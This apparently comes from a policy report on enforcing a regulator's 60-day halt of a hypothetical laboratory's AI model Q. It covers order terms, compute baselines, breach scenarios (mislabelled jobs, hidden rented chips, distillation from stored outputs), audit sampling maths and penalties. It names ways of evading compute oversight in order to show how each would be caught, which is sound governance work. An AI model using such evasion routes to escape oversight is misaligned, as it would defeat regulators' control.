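Suppose Congress has given a regulator the necessary authority, and the regulator orders the hypothetical laboratory to halt Q for 60 days while it repairs the model's safeguards. The laboratory has 100 racks. Of these, 34 serve customers, 25 work on Q's class, 35 run experiments for Q's successor and 6 do safety research. The order could have these terms:

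1. **Model class.** The laboratory may not train, test or use Q, its siblings or any model derived from them, apart from the work that clause 10 permits.
2. **Standstill.** All other capability research, including work on Q's successor, may use no more racks than it did before the order.
3. **Cumulative compute.** Training runs that contribute to one model count as a single run, whoever owns the chips, and a distilled model's total includes its teacher's compute.
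4. **Baseline.** Within five days, the laboratory hands over its scheduling and billing records for the previous 90 days, a list of all the chips it owns or rents, and an inventory of the outputs it has stored from Q.
5. **Weekly reports.** Three days after each week ends, the laboratory reports its chip time by purpose. The figures must add up to the whole fleet, including idle chips.
6. **Notices.** The laboratory gives 24 hours' notice before any use of chips grows by more than five racks in total since the baseline, and before it rents capacity in or out.
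7. **Auditors.** Outside auditors can see the scheduler, job records, model files and invoices, and can interview staff.
8. **Employees.** Everyone who can start a job receives a copy of the order and a protected channel to the regulator.
9. **Penalties.** Fines rise with the amount of forbidden computation, and false reports carry a separate penalty.
10. **Exemptions.** A named list of safety projects may use Q, up to a fixed number of racks.
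11. **Restart.** The order names the tests that Q must pass, and who will judge them. It expires on day 60 unless the regulator renews it with reasons.

The standstill deals with the main objection to a narrow stop, which is that the laboratory could add Q's 25 racks to the successor and speed it up. Under the standstill, the successor keeps its 35 racks, and the other 25 have to serve customers, do permitted safety work, go to outside tenants or stay idle. Capability research falls from 60 racks to 35, or by 42%. The regulator can also set a lower limit. A limit of zero would stop all frontier work, so the same reporting system could support a narrow stop or a much wider one.

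A standstill needs a baseline that the laboratory cannot easily inflate. If the laboratory expected the order and moved ten extra racks to the successor two weeks beforehand, a snapshot on the day of the order would show 45 racks, while the average over the previous 90 days would be 36.6. Records from before the order are also more trustworthy because staff had little reason to disguise jobs when they labelled them. This advantage would shrink with each later order, as laboratories learned to label their work with a future baseline in mind.

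The cumulative count prevents a laboratory from avoiding a threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones. If it trained four models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each and merged them, the result would count as 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold, although each run was well below it. Cloud companies could help with the count. Ansari describes a proposal for them to track each customer's accumulated chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at code or data. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a warning at the halfway point would come after about 560,000 H100-hours.

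The exemption needs the most judgement, since work on Q's safeguards may improve Q in other ways. Publishing the results would remove much of the temptation to misuse it. Researchers who feared revealing too much could ask the auditors for permission to withhold more, as the AI Futures Project suggests, though the auditors would still see the unredacted records. The group also considers keeping the research private and having auditors estimate how much the company would gain from using the capability insights in frontier models. The private version seems more practical for a 60-day order, because researchers could not prepare much for publication in that time and details of Q's weaknesses might help attackers.

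### Sixty days under the order

The table follows several possible breaches. They are separate cases, and each begins at the start of a reporting week.

| Starts on | What the laboratory does | What would expose it | Likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 8 | Adds 15 freed racks to the successor without giving notice, but reports them accurately | The weekly report shows 50 racks of capability research against a limit of 35 | Day 17 |
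| Day 15 | Adds 12 racks to the successor and reports them as customer service | Invoices do not match the reported chip time, and auditors sample the jobs | Soon after day 24 |
| Day 22 | Rents 8 racks to a rival and leaves them out of its report | The total falls 56 rack-days short of a full week for the fleet | Day 31 |
| Day 29 | Trains a small model on stored outputs from Q | A job record lists data from the inventory, or an engineer reports it | Uncertain |
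| Day 36 | Rents outside chips for the successor through another company | The cloud provider's customer checks | Uncertain |
| Day 43 | Uses exempt safety racks to make Q better at hacking | Auditors compare the jobs with the approved projects | At the next review |

The first case shows why reports have to be frequent. When the regulator receives the report on day 17, the laboratory has already used 150 rack-days on forbidden work, or 10% of the 1,500 rack-days the order was meant to take from Q's class over the whole stop. If reports were monthly and due ten days after the month ended, the regulator would find out on day 40, after the laboratory had used 495 rack-days, or 33%, on forbidden work. A quarterly report would arrive after the stop had ended.

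In the second case, the laboratory claims to be using all 25 freed racks for customers, but 12 are running experiments. Its customer racks have supposedly increased from 34 to 59, while its invoices have grown much less. This alone would not prove a breach, since the laboratory might have lowered its prices or let customers enjoy faster answers. It does give auditors a reason to look at jobs, and they need surprisingly few. If they pick n jobs at random, weighted by chip time, their chance of picking at least one forbidden job is

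chance of finding one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

where f is the forbidden share of the chip time. Here f is 12 ÷ 59, or about 20%, and a sample of 20 jobs would include a hidden experiment 99% of the time. If auditors recognised only half of the hidden experiments they saw, they would still find one 88% of the time.

Small breaches are harder to find. With one hidden rack among 59, a sample of 20 jobs would include a forbidden one only 29% of the time, though six weekly samples would raise that to 87%. One rack is only 4% of what the order freed, so missing it would barely weaken a standstill. But missing it might matter a lot if the laboratory used the rack to distil Q.

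Distillation is the hardest of these breaches to detect from totals because it takes so little compute. If the laboratory generated Q's answers before the order, Q doesn't have to run during the stop. The inventory of stored outputs helps only if it is complete, and a laboratory could rewrite the answers to hide where they came from. The regulator would then depend on employees to report the breach. Anthropic's delay gave its staff little to report, but under a written order that forbids training on Q's outputs, an engineer could report a specific violation. According to Mätzler, the AI Office already has a whistleblower tool, which could receive such reports in Europe.

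The laboratory's own reports are useless for finding chips outside its declared fleet. Ansari rates cloud billing records as usable now, but each provider's records cover only its own customers, and none cover chips that a company keeps on its own premises. The regulator would have to compare the laboratory's list of chips with records from suppliers, cloud companies and electricity utilities, and could still miss an undeclared cluster abroad.

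The penalty has to exceed what the laboratory expects to gain:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose a laboratory with a fleet the size of OpenAI's diverted 15% of its chips in breach of a stop. Those chips would rent for about $14 million a day at the H100 price of March 2026. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would equal less than two hours of that rent. A European-style fine of 3% on a company with $50 billion in annual turnover would be $1.5 billion, or more than three months' rent. The rent only approximates what the laboratory would gain, which could be much more if the breach put it ahead of a rival. A regulator could therefore add a penalty in compute, for example by taking two rack-days from the laboratory's research allowance for each one it misused.

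If Q passed its tests on day 45, the laboratory could resume with a small run, then a larger one, while the weekly reports continued until day 60. If Q failed, the regulator could renew the order. The laboratory should not judge those tests alone, as OpenAI did in September, because each extra day of the stop costs it money. But independent evaluators would need to be ready before the stop began, or the laboratory might wait weeks to resume after repairing the model.

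### Comparing the burdens

Each kind of stop requires different records and leaves a different amount of capacity idle. The comparison assumes that paying users take up half of any capacity a rule moves to customers, and that the laboratory's fleet is as large as OpenAI's. The 70/25/5 floor is the AI Futures Project's split between customers, published safety research and capability research.

| | Class pause with standstill | 70/25/5 floor | Fleet-wide stop with safety exempt |
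|---|---|---|---|
| Main report | Weekly chip time by purpose | Chip time by purpose, averaged over a month or quarter | A list of the chips that stay on |
| Work that auditors examine | Up to 41 racks of research, and samples from customer racks | Samples from 70 customer racks, and what the 25 safety racks publish | 6 safety racks |
| Duration | 60 days | Indefinite | 60 days |
| Racks left idle | 12.5 | 18 | 94 |
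| Rental value lost in 60 days | About $0.7 billion | About $1 billion | About $5.4 billion |

The class pause requires the most work from auditors, though it requires the least from customers. It also needs the most detailed legal text, which has to define the class, the derived models and the capability research that the standstill limits. A floor needs fewer definitions, but it requires reporting indefinitely, and if the limit is a quarterly average, a laboratory can use most of the quarter's research allowance in one burst. A fleet-wide stop requires little paperwork but causes an enormous loss of income.

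Auditing costs little by comparison. Twenty auditors at $500,000 a year each would cost about $1.6 million for 60 days. The 25% of the fleet that the order takes from Q's class would rent for that much in about an hour and a half. Even if audits cost 50 times more, they would cost far less than switching off the racks that serve customers. A government that rejects a narrow stop because checking it is expensive would have to explain why it prefers a fleet-wide stop that costs billions more.

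### Secrets and staff

Confidentiality is a more serious objection than cost. Sixty days of job records would show which experiments a laboratory thinks are promising, and a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would want that information. Sending all the records to a government office would add another place they could be stolen from. The regulator can avoid most of this risk by receiving only the weekly totals, while auditors read the underlying records on the laboratory's premises and report violations.

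The laboratory could also give the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records, which is a short number calculated from them. It reveals nothing useful about their contents but changes if anyone alters them. Auditors could then confirm in week six that nobody had rewritten the records from week two. Fingerprints would not show that the original records were true, but they fit the standard Ansari recommends for hardware, which is to make tampering evident because preventing it is unrealistic against a determined state.

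If chips counted their own operations, the counts would be harder to falsify than written records. Ansari cites estimates that such metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A regulator that wants a workable order before the early 2030s would therefore have to rely on records and people.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari warns that monitoring individual requests to a model affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. Auditors therefore shouldn't routinely read customers' prompts. They can start with invoices, chip time and account identity, and look at content only when an account appears to belong to the laboratory or to a firm working for it. This could miss a researcher who uses an ordinary customer's account to get help with Q's successor, but one person with one account would not use many racks.

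The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. An auditor has to recognise an experiment for Q's successor from its code, and most people with that skill work for the laboratories. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and can bring in independent experts under the AI Act, but it already deals with dozens of companies. A US regulator would probably have to hire from the few organisations that test models now. It would also need rules against auditors going straight to work for the company they had audited or one of its competitors.

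A laboratory and its regulator could practise before any emergency. For one month, without stopping anything, the laboratory could produce the weekly reports while the auditors looked for jobs it had deliberately mislabelled. This would cost little and show how often the auditors missed one. It would also produce the first baseline, so a later order could take effect without five days of argument about what the chips had been doing.
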